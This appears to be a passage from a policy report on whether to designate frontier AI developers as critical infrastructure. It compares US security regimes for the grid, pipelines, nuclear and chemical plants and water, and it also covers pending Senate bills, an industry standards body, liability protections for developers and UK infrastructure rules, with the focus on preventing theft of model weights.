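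### Why the help may stay limited

CISA designed many of its services for organisations with little security expertise of their own. The June order likewise directs CISA to make security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A free scan can greatly improve a small water company's security, but OpenAI's own engineers could discover most of what it would show.

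Better services would need specialists, but CISA is short of staff. Montgomery reported in April that, by CISA's own assessment, 40% of posts in its key mission areas were vacant. An FBI agent who understands both AI training and Chinese espionage would also be hard to find.

The government may also share information late or not at all. Montgomery told Congress that CISA had still not released a four-year-old study of telecommunications weaknesses, despite promising to. In 2025 the administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating Salt Typhoon. A developer that expects designation to bring timely intelligence should ask for a written deadline.

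Companies also have reasons to keep agencies out. Every outside inspector might see the weights or learn how to steal them. A developer may also fear that an agency invited to check its security will use what it learns for other purposes. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A lab that has seen this may hesitate to call the NSA about a suspicious login.

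A designation could reduce that fear by separating security assistance from regulation. The team that helps defend a developer should not decide whether its models can be released. It should also need the developer's permission to share what it finds, unless the law requires a report. The developer should be able to supervise every visit. The FBI could begin by assigning one counterintelligence agent to each of the few frontier developers. This would not require a new sector or access to model weights.

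## Setting mandatory security standards

Designating frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not let any agency dictate how OpenAI guards its model weights. Sectors with binding security rules got them from separate laws, often after a disaster had exposed the limits of voluntary measures. Binding rules for AI developers would also require a separate law, and its drafters can learn from how the existing laws have worked.

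### Where the power comes from

The list of critical infrastructure sectors contains no security requirements, and a sector's lead agency can only recommend measures. Federal policy encourages industries to agree on resilience standards, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a company that ignores an agreed standard breaks no law. An agency can fine the company only after Congress sets out which companies mandatory rules cover, who writes the rules and what the penalties are.

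Congress did this for the grid, pipelines, nuclear plants and chemical plants. In water, the EPA tried to manage without a new law.

| Sector | Legal basis | Who writes the rules | How officials check | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage grid | Federal Power Act, as amended in 2005 | An industry body, with federal approval | Regular audits, spot checks, self-reports | Up to more than $1.5 million per violation per day |
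| Pipelines | Transport security law of 2001 | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Approval of each operator's plan, inspections | Daily fines |
| Nuclear plants | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | On-site inspectors, mock attacks | Fines, loss of licence |
| Chemical plants, until 2023 | Temporary laws of 2006 and 2014 | Department of Homeland Security | Approval of each site's plan, inspections | Daily fines, closure orders |
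| Drinking water, 2023 | New reading of older drinking water rules | EPA | State inspectors, during routine surveys | State enforcement |

### The electric grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Grid reliability standards were voluntary, and Congress made them mandatory two years later. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts each standard and puts it to a vote of utilities, large customers and other groups, where it needs two-thirds support. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject, but cannot write the standard itself.

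The first cybersecurity standards for electric utilities let the companies decide which of their assets were critical. This gave them a reason to list few, because only listed assets brought costs. In 2009 NERC's security chief reported that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later set fixed thresholds, such as 1,500 megawatts for a power plant. An AI rule should likewise not let developers decide which of their models are worth protecting.

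Penalties for violating mandatory standards can be large. In 2019 a utility that press reports identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. But setting new standards is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard requiring utilities to monitor for intruders who had already got past their outer defences. FERC approved the resulting standard in June 2025, and the first compliance deadline is in October 2028. A frontier lab could train several generations of models between the order and that deadline.

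No known cyberattack has caused a blackout in the United States. This is weak evidence that mandatory standards work, because the Chinese group Volt Typhoon got into energy networks despite them and may have been waiting to attack.

If the frontier AI sector copied this model with only six developers voting, any three could block a standard, so the vote would need to include cloud companies, major customers and outside security experts. AI also has no equivalent of FERC, so Congress would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.

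### Pipelines

Before the ransomware attack of May 2021, Colonial Pipeline had put off a voluntary TSA security review. Twenty days after the attack, TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report incidents and name a cybersecurity coordinator. It could act quickly because the 2001 law lets it skip public comment when a threat is urgent.

In July 2021 TSA added a directive listing many specific measures and deadlines. Operators complained that some of these requirements did not suit the computers that run pumps and valves, where an ill-timed update can interrupt the flow. A year later TSA rewrote the directive to require outcomes rather than specific measures. Operators had to separate their control systems from office networks, limit access, watch for intruders and fix known flaws. Each operator proposed how to do this, and TSA approved the plan. TSA has kept renewing these temporary directives,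 and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

It is hard to tell whether pipelines are now safer, partly because the plans are confidential. TSA also started with few experts. Congress's auditors found that its pipeline security staff had fallen to one person in 2014 and numbered six in 2018.

An emergency power to issue security orders without public comment would suit frontier AI. If a spy stole one lab's weights through a flaw in widely used server software, an agency could order every other lab to fix the same flaw within days. But without public comment, the agency may also issue bad orders, as TSA's early rewrite suggests. Each AI order should expire after a year unless the agency turns it into an ordinary rule.

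### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes security a condition of the licence that every US nuclear plant needs to operate. It describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and skills, and keeps the details secret. At least every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach the equipment that real attackers would need to destroy. In the 1990s, such exercises found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, although the plants knew the date in advance. The NRC strengthened its requirements after the attacks of September 2001.

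This is the best model for protecting secret weights. It starts from the attacker, as RAND's security levels do, and it tests whether the defences work rather than whether the paperwork is complete. Frontier AI also has few sites to test, and companies of this size could afford a mock theft of a decoy file every year.

Licensing frontier AI developers would require an act of Congress. The rules would also have to address attacks by foreign governments, which are the main threat to frontier labs. A 1967 Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule excuses nuclear plants from designing defences against an attack by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because the US government is supposed to deal with those attackers. An AI rule would have to say which defences the developer must pay for and which the government will provide.

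The nuclear model is also slow. The NRC adopted its cybersecurity rule in 2009, and plants took until about 2017 to implement it fully.

### Chemical plants

The chemical programme covered about 3,200 plants that held dangerous substances. It set 18 security outcomes, such as controlling access and preventing theft, with stricter requirements for plants in the higher of its four risk tiers. Each plant wrote its own security plan, and Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan just because it lacked a particular measure.

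This flexibility suited an industry that ranged from refineries to small warehouses, but it required officials to judge every plan individually. In 2013 Congress's auditors estimated that the department needed another seven to nine years to clear its backlog, though officials later sped up the reviews. With about six frontier developers, a backlog would be less of a danger than a shortage of reviewers who understand the technology.

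The programme ended because Congress had authorised it only temporarily, and in July 2023 a single senator blocked a quick extension. Plants no longer had to follow their security plans. In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system that plants had used to send CISA those plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any, but could not rule out that they had seen them. An AI regulator should inspect developers' security plans at the developers' premises where it can, and avoid keeping a full set.

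### Why the water requirement failed

States regularly inspect public water systems under federal rules that cover equipment, operation and maintenance. In March 2023 the EPA announced in a memorandum that these inspections had to include cybersecurity, because computers now control the equipment. It issued the memorandum without the public comment that a new rule normally needs.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty while claiming only to interpret an existing one. They also pointed to a less demanding law that Congress passed in 2018, which requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. In July 2023 a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum without ruling on the merits, and the EPA withdrew it that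 October.

The memorandum also had practical weaknesses. State inspectors whose expertise was in pumps and chlorine would have had to judge network security, and small utilities worried about the cost. But its weak legal basis made it easy for opponents to stop. The same approach would be riskier today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

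An agency that relied on a designation to regulate AI labs would be in a weaker position than the EPA, which at least had a statute for regulating its industry. Export controls are the closest existing power. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used them to restrict sending the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export law mainly governs where weights may go and only indirectly affects how a lab protects them in the United States.

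### One requirement written in two styles

Suppose a regulator wants to limit who can copy model weights. In the style of the grid standards, the rule might read:

> The developer must list every system that holds a covered model's weights and update the list within five days of a change. No more than 20 people may have permission to copy the weights. The developer must end a person's access within 24 hours of their leaving the company. The developer must keep a record of every copy for three years.

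In the style of the chemical programme, it might read:

> The developer must prevent unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, and must detect and stop any attempt before a useful part of the weights leaves its control. It must submit a plan for doing so. The regulator may not reject the plan only because it lacks a particular measure.

| Event | Grid style | Chemical style |
|---|---|---|
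| An engineer's login still works a week after they leave | Violation, even if nobody uses it | Violation only if the plan promised to end access sooner |
| A lab lets 25 people copy the weights, under close monitoring | Violation | Acceptable if the regulator approved the plan |
| One of the 20 approved people sells a copy | No violation if the lab kept its records | Violation, if anyone finds out |
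| An AI agent has permission to copy the weights | No violation, because the limit counts people | The regulator can reject the plan if it leaves the agent unchecked |
| A rival distils the model through paid accounts | No violation | No violation, because nobody copied the weights |

An auditor could check compliance with the grid-style rule from records in a few days, and a developer would know exactly what to do. But the rule covers only the risks its drafters thought of. It could realistically miss AI agents, which labs increasingly allow to work on the labs' own systems. The chemical-style rule covers new methods of theft, but a regulator may learn that a security plan was inadequate only after the weights have been stolen.

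A frontier AI rule should combine a short list of fixed minimum measures with a general duty to prevent theft, and use mock thefts to test whether labs meet that duty. The fixed measures would catch careless labs, and the tests would show whether a careful lab's defences work.

Self-certification would be a poor substitute for these tests. In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the risk assessment law, and that some had never changed default passwords. The inspected systems may not have been typical. But stolen model weights are harder to notice than a stopped water pump, so a lab can honestly certify that its weights are secure after someone has copied them.

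The regulator should take comments from developers but write the rules itself, because a vote among so few companies would give each too much power. It should review the fixed measures every year.

### Senator Warner's bills

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a package of AI bills. The main security bill is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5061. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), Warner's office describes it as creating a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment.

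The bill would require developers to give the NSA each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, but would not require them to secure their models. The NSA would test each model and offer nonbinding guidance. Developers would not have to delay a release if the NSA had not finished testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A new board under NIST would recommend cybersecurity measures and ways to assess the risks from employees with access to models, but could not enforce them.

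A developer that failed to provide access would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, a year's violation would cost $36.5 million, or about 0.3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The duty also begins only shortly before release, so a lab would not have to give the NSA access to its strongest model if it kept that model for internal use, even though spies may want that model most. The bill would also create another copy of each released model's weights, which the NSA would have to protect.

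The data centre bill, S. 5054, contains no security standards. According to King & Spalding, it would require facilities with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to disclose their water use, electricity use and backup power, and fine those that knowingly fail to do so up to $100,000 a day. It would also deny a tax break to AI data centres that lack a green-building certificate. The disclosures would include backup capacity and the amount of fuel stored on site. Local communities have good reasons to want this information, but these two figures would also help an attacker estimate how long a site could run without the grid. Congress could let the lead agency withhold them.

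Warner went further in September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new models 45 days before release. The bill would therefore give the government power to set mandatory standards, which a critical infrastructure designation does not.

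On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He is working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", a possible compromise under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This rule would be outcome-based, and its value would depend on whether anyone in the department could judge the developers' answers.

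None of Warner's bills appears to have become law by early December. S. 5061 went to the Commerce Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*, so Cruz has a large say over its future too. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

### The companies' proposal for a self-regulatory body

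The leading developers have proposed a system closer to how the United States oversees stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms and fines those that break the rules. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models with industry input. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the body's planned name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, nothing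 public showed that it had begun to enforce any standards.

The companies have a reasonable case. They know their own systems, they can pay enough to attract good engineers, and a private body can revise a technical standard without waiting for Congress. A standard they agree on this year might also protect more model weights than a law passed in 2028.

But FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If no law required developers to join an AI body, Anthropic could carry on as before after being expelled, and any developer could resign to avoid a costly security standard.

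FINRA also oversees about 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Three companies would dominate the AI body from the start, and might agree on standards that they already meet or that newer rivals cannot afford. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also doubts that self-regulation would be enough. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asks for binding standards written by the government, "not AI companies", and mandatory independent audits.

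The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. Its 29 September agreement with technology executives, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to Roll Call, the agreement does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations over time.

The regulator's design will matter more than whether it is called a FINRA, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues. The private body could draft technical standards for protecting model weights and run routine audits. Congress would need to make membership compulsory for any company that holds the secret weights of a frontier model. It should also let a federal agency reject a weak standard and, if the industry's second attempt is no better, write its own, a power FERC lacks. The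 agency, with help from the NSA, should run the mock thefts, because companies should not choose their own testers.

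## Legal protections and liabilities for AI developers

Companies that face new security duties usually ask for legal protection in return. The request can cover several different things, which designation would affect in different ways:

- **Protection for sharing** stops people suing a company because it passed on a warning.
- **Protection for submissions** keeps what a company tells the government away from journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers.
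- **Limits on damages** reduce what a company pays when its failure hurts people.
- **New duties** work against a company, because victims can cite a broken rule, or even ignored advice, as evidence of carelessness.

AI developers already have most of the legal protection available for sharing and submitting information. Limits on damages come from statutes written for particular industries and products, and designation would not extend those limits to AI. Designation would probably lead to more official guidance, which victims could use in court.

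### Sharing warnings under the 2015 law

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing threat information because they feared lawsuits and antitrust claims. Lawfare reports that these fears held companies back even where there was no real legal risk. Congress responded with the 2015 information-sharing law. Its liability section, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to promptly dismiss suits against private companies for monitoring networks or for sharing or receiving threat information, if the companies followed the law's conditions.

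The law covers "cyber threat indicators", which are details needed to describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or stop one. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of an engineering company that tells similar companies which types of files an intruder took. An AI developer could likewise tell its rivals how someone had copied its model weights. The law would probably not cover sharing a hacked computer's entire hard drive, since most of the contents would be unrelated to the attack.

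The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets the conditions. A company's sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must first remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also keep the shared material secure and follow any lawful limits the sender puts on its use. Private companies in any sector can qualify.

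An antitrust exemption lets OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange warnings, but it does not let them agree on prices. Information they share with the federal government is exempt from public records laws and keeps its trade secret status. Regulators cannot use it to act against a company's lawful activity, but it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

Immunity from lawsuits also depends on which agency a company warns first. The company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's automated feed, web form or email address, although it can also go to its own federal regulator. According to DHS and DOJ, a company that first tells another agency keeps the other protections but does not get immunity, even if that agency forwards the warning immediately. A developer that called the NSA or Commerce's AI testing centre first could lose immunity without realising it. If Commerce led an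 AI sector, it should instruct developers to send each warning to CISA first.

The law might not cover a warning about paid accounts suspected of distillation, because it has the same exclusion for breaches of consumer terms as CIRCIA's proposed rule. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the current definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation.

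### A law with six days left

The 2015 law is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the two lapses to 1 October–12 November 2025 and 31 January–3 February 2026. Congress ended each lapse with a short renewal, and a stopgap funding bill set the current expiry date in September 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

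*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if Congress also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

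Companies may still share information while the law has lapsed, but the law does not protect what they share during that time. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, a former CISA official said that information shared before the first lapse would stay protected. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that companies might share less after an expiry, and that the market for outside security services might collapse.

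So far the effects look milder. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to it. That matters for AI because a group of frontier developers would be starting from scratch. Bureaucracy Times also reports that experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

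### Keeping submissions out of court

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security, such as a list of weak points in a data centre. The company must attach a statement asking for protection. The Act then exempts the submission from the Freedom of Information Act. It also bars the government and anyone else from using the submission "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, if the company submitted it in good faith.

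Designation could help a little here. The act protects information about critical infrastructure, which it defines using the 2001 wording, not the list of sectors. A developer can already argue that its weights meet that definition, but official designation would make the argument much easier to win.

Security plans that developers had to file under binding standards would not qualify for the confidentiality protection given to voluntary submissions. The U.S. Code counts a submission as voluntary only if the agency has not used legal power to compel it. Any law that requires such plans therefore needs its own confidentiality clause.

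CIRCIA separately protects incident reports, though these protections will matter mainly once CISA's rule takes effect. According to Fein and colleagues, reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, submitting one does not waive legal privilege, and its contents cannot be the basis for enforcement. Courts also cannot admit a report, or any draft written solely to prepare it, as evidence. A company that reports only after a subpoena loses these protections.

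The 2002 act and CIRCIA protect documents submitted to the government, but not the facts in them. If a server log shows that a departed engineer's password still worked, victims can demand the log from the developer, even though they cannot use the developer's report to CISA.

### Limits on damages have their own statutes

The SAFETY Act of 2002 encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism technology by limiting their liability if it fails in an attack. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the technology and sets how much insurance the seller must carry. That amount caps the seller's liability, and victims cannot win punitive damages. A higher level of approval, called certification, gives the seller a defence that usually defeats a victim's claim entirely, unless the seller misled the department.

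Applicants do not need to belong to a critical infrastructure sector. Stadium owners have won approval for their own security programmes, and the cybersecurity company FireEye won certification for its malware detection in 2015. A developer could seek approval for the system that guards its weights.

The limits apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares that an attack was an act of terrorism under the statute. No Secretary is known to have done so in the act's first two decades. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas festival in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the act protected it because its security contractor had certification. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay victims up to $800 million, so no court ruled on the argument. The act's protection would be even less certain if a theft by a foreign spy were followed months later by a criminal's attack.

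The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability and provides a fund for victims. It was passed decades before the government kept a list of critical infrastructure sectors. Each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total across about 95 reactors. Once that money runs out, operators owe nothing more and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

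A version of the Price-Anderson system for AI would have a much smaller compensation pool. Six developers paying $166 million each would raise about $1 billion, though companies of this size could pay more. Price-Anderson also excludes claims arising from an act of war. The drafters of an AI version would have to specify whether an attack by a foreign state counts as an act of war, since otherwise the exclusion might rule out the cases the system was meant to cover.

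The new partnership councils are not a substitute for either statute. HSToday's *DHS Finalizing Replacement for Disbanded Critical Infrastructure Security Council, Sources Say* (2026) mentioned unspecified "changes around liability" in the plans for ANCHOR-CI, but DHS cannot cap victims' damages by publishing a notice.

### When voluntary guidance becomes evidence

To win a negligence case, victims generally have to prove that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their harm. If the company broke a binding safety rule, courts in many states treat that as conclusive proof that it failed to take reasonable care. Voluntary guidance is weaker evidence, but a jury can still consider it. A company can be found negligent even if it followed common practice. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because the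 tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios.

CISA's CI Fortify initiative shows how federal advice could enter such a case. CISA announced the initiative in May 2026, asking infrastructure operators to prepare for a conflict in which attackers are already inside their control systems and outside connections are unreliable. The agency said operators should be able to disconnect from other networks and keep essential services running for weeks or months, and should practise replacing compromised equipment and switching to manual control.

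*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the initiative is not binding regulation but calls it a federal baseline that "will be difficult to ignore post-incident". It predicts that the initiative will raise expectations in litigation, insurance disputes and regulators' examinations. The firm sells advice on this subject, and its alert cites no case in which a court has relied on CI Fortify. Still, the prediction fits how negligence law works, because a lawyer can ask an executive whether the company had read CISA's advice and why it did nothing.

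CI Fortify covers control systems and continuous service, so it would have little bearing on a laboratory's failure to guard its weights. But a lead agency for AI would be expected to recommend measures written for developers. If the agency recommended hardware limits on outgoing data, a developer that had not installed them would have to justify that choice, and one that had could cite the recommendation in its defence.

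### A lawsuit over stolen weights

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen login to copy a developer's unreleased model. Six months later, criminals use the copy to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down a hospital chain. Several patients suffer serious injuries and the chain loses $300 million. The patients and the chain sue the developer, though none of them were its customers.

Victims of crimes committed with stolen model weights may struggle to show that the developer owed them a duty, because courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. Judges have disagreed, for instance, about whether a car owner who leaves the keys in the ignition is liable when a thief runs someone over. Designation would help victims because an official finding that stolen weights endanger the public would make it harder for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

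The victims could cite RAND's 2024 recommendations and the developer's own promises as evidence of carelessness. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and a gap between what a developer published and what it did would damage its defense.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Investigators would have to establish which model the criminals used, and the developer would reply that the criminals could have found the flaw with a freely available model. If an expert found the flaw with such a model in an afternoon, the case would probably fail. Many courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

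| Law or document | What it would do in this case | What it would not do | Effect of designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing law | Block a claim that the developer's warning to other labs was unlawful | Block the claim that it guarded the weights badly | None |
| 2002 act | Stop victims directly using a protected submission | Hide the developer's own logs and emails | Makes protection easier to obtain |
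| CIRCIA, once in effect | Keep the incident report out of evidence | Hide records made for other reasons | Little, since the proposed rule already covers large developers |
| SAFETY Act | Cap damages if the department had approved the technology and declared an act of terrorism | Help a developer that had never applied | None |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nothing, because it covers nuclear accidents | Limit or fund any of the claims | None |
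| Official guidance on guarding weights | Help whichever side it supports | Decide the case by itself | Makes such guidance more likely |

A developer that warned everyone promptly could therefore have strong protection for its warnings but none against the $300 million claim. The 2015 law does not require companies to issue warnings or to act on those they receive.

### Whether developers should get a shield

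The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 2020 proposal, which was never enacted, would have shielded designated companies from liability only if they met their security and reporting duties. The developer in the hospital case could have asked the court to dismiss the claim if it had met those duties, but would have had to defend itself if it had ignored them.

Supporters of a liability shield can argue that no private company should have to insure the country against foreign intelligence services. One lawsuit could bankrupt a small lab with excellent security. A clear defence also gives executives a reason to pay for protection now, whereas in an ordinary negligence case they learn only years later whether they had done enough. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a similar defence against certain data breach claims if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework.

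The main objection to a liability shield is that it would remove the threat of lawsuits, one of the few things that make developers consider the harm a theft does to other people. A shield would also leave injured patients to pay for someone else's poor security.

The strength of the objection depends on the type of shield and how often victims win. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. Suppose also that a theft costs the developer $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion. Cases are hard to prove, so assume victims recover only a tenth of their losses on average, or $500 million. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost.

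| Legal rule | Without the measure | With the measure | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuits | $75 million | $80 million | No |
| Shield for everyone | $50 million | $70 million | No |
| Shield only for developers with the measure | $75 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Victims always recover in full | $300 million | $170 million | Yes |

The measure is well worth buying from society's perspective because it prevents $180 million in expected losses a year. An unconditional liability shield makes the developer even less likely to buy it. In this example, a conditional shield works better than ordinary lawsuits because it frees the developer from the remaining claims if it buys the measure. If victims usually recovered their full losses in court, a shield would be unnecessary.

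A conditional liability shield improves security only if developers must adopt effective safeguards to qualify. If a developer could qualify with $1 million of paperwork that left the risk of theft at 5%, its expected cost would be $51 million, and it would choose the paperwork. Even under a good standard, a developer has little legal reason to exceed the requirements.

The record of the 2015 law is inconclusive, though it suggests that fear of lawsuits can keep newcomers from sharing warnings. Sharing a warning takes little effort and harms almost nobody, so immunity for sharing needs much less justification than immunity for failing to protect the model weights.

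Congress should renew the 2015 law for the long term and add distillation to its definitions, whether or not AI becomes a sector. It should consider shielding developers from damages only in combination with binding standards and independent mock thefts. The shield should exclude developers that concealed a breach or acted recklessly. Developers it does cover should have to carry insurance or pay into a common fund, so that victims like the hospital patients still receive some compensation.

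## How far UK critical national infrastructure rules reach

A British minister could make frontier AI developers critical national infrastructure by announcing it. They would get closer help from the security agencies but no new legal duties, because those come from separate cybersecurity regulations. A bill now close to passing would extend those regulations to data centres and important suppliers, but it would do little to protect an unreleased model.

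### The definition and who applies it

The UK definition covers assets, systems, networks, processes and essential workers whose "loss or compromise" could do major damage to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state.

The UK definition suits frontier AI better than the American one because "compromise" covers copying model weights, and harm to national security counts even if no service stops.

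The UK government divides critical national infrastructure into 14 sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data infrastructure, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. AI is not one of them. In 2024, US officials declined to make space a sector, though it is one in the UK.

Each sector has one or more lead government departments, which decide what in the sector is critical. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* describes how a department maps the sector's essential functions, the systems that provide them and the organisations that run those systems, then records what would happen if each system failed. Like CISA's approach, this method could overlook stolen weights, even though the UK definition is broad enough to include them.

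The UK's list of critical national infrastructure sectors is administrative. No act of Parliament contains it or sets a procedure for changing it, so ministers can add a sector faster than the US government usually does, and later ministers can remove that sector just as easily.

### Data centres since September 2024

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. This was the first new designation since 2015, according to Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*. The government said the status would let it support the industry during critical incidents. It promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordination with the emergency services. It also presented the decision as part of a drive for economic growth, alongside a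 proposed data centre in Hertfordshire costing nearly £4 billion.

The designation did not require data centres to do anything. The government proposed binding security duties 14 months later, in a bill that is still before Parliament. According to Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website, the bill is likely to have little practical effect until about 2028, because ministers must first consult on detailed regulations. If so, the duties will take effect more than three years after the designation.

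Much of the policy since then has aimed to get data centres built. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, covers resilience in the last of its six chapters, after planning rules, AI Growth Zones, electricity and water.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's existing rules are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which put an EU directive into British law. They cover operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend them but is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill returns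 to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

| Type of organisation | When the bill would cover it | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre that serves other companies | Rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Data centre that serves only its owner | Rated IT load of at least 10 megawatts | Ofcom |
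| Cloud service, search engine or online marketplace | The provider is medium-sized or large | Information Commission |
| Managed service provider, which runs customers' IT | The provider is medium-sized or large | Information Commission |
| Critical supplier | A regulator designates it, whatever its size | The regulator that designates it |

Covered organisations must take proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on. The regulations define security to include the confidentiality of data on those systems, so the duty covers data breaches as well as outages.

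An organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data centres, digital services and managed service providers would also have to warn customers likely to have been harmed.

Under the bill as introduced, organisations would have had to consider whether an incident had compromised data about a service's users. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) widened this to any data relating to the service. Stolen model weights arguably fit that description once the model is on sale, but probably not before then.

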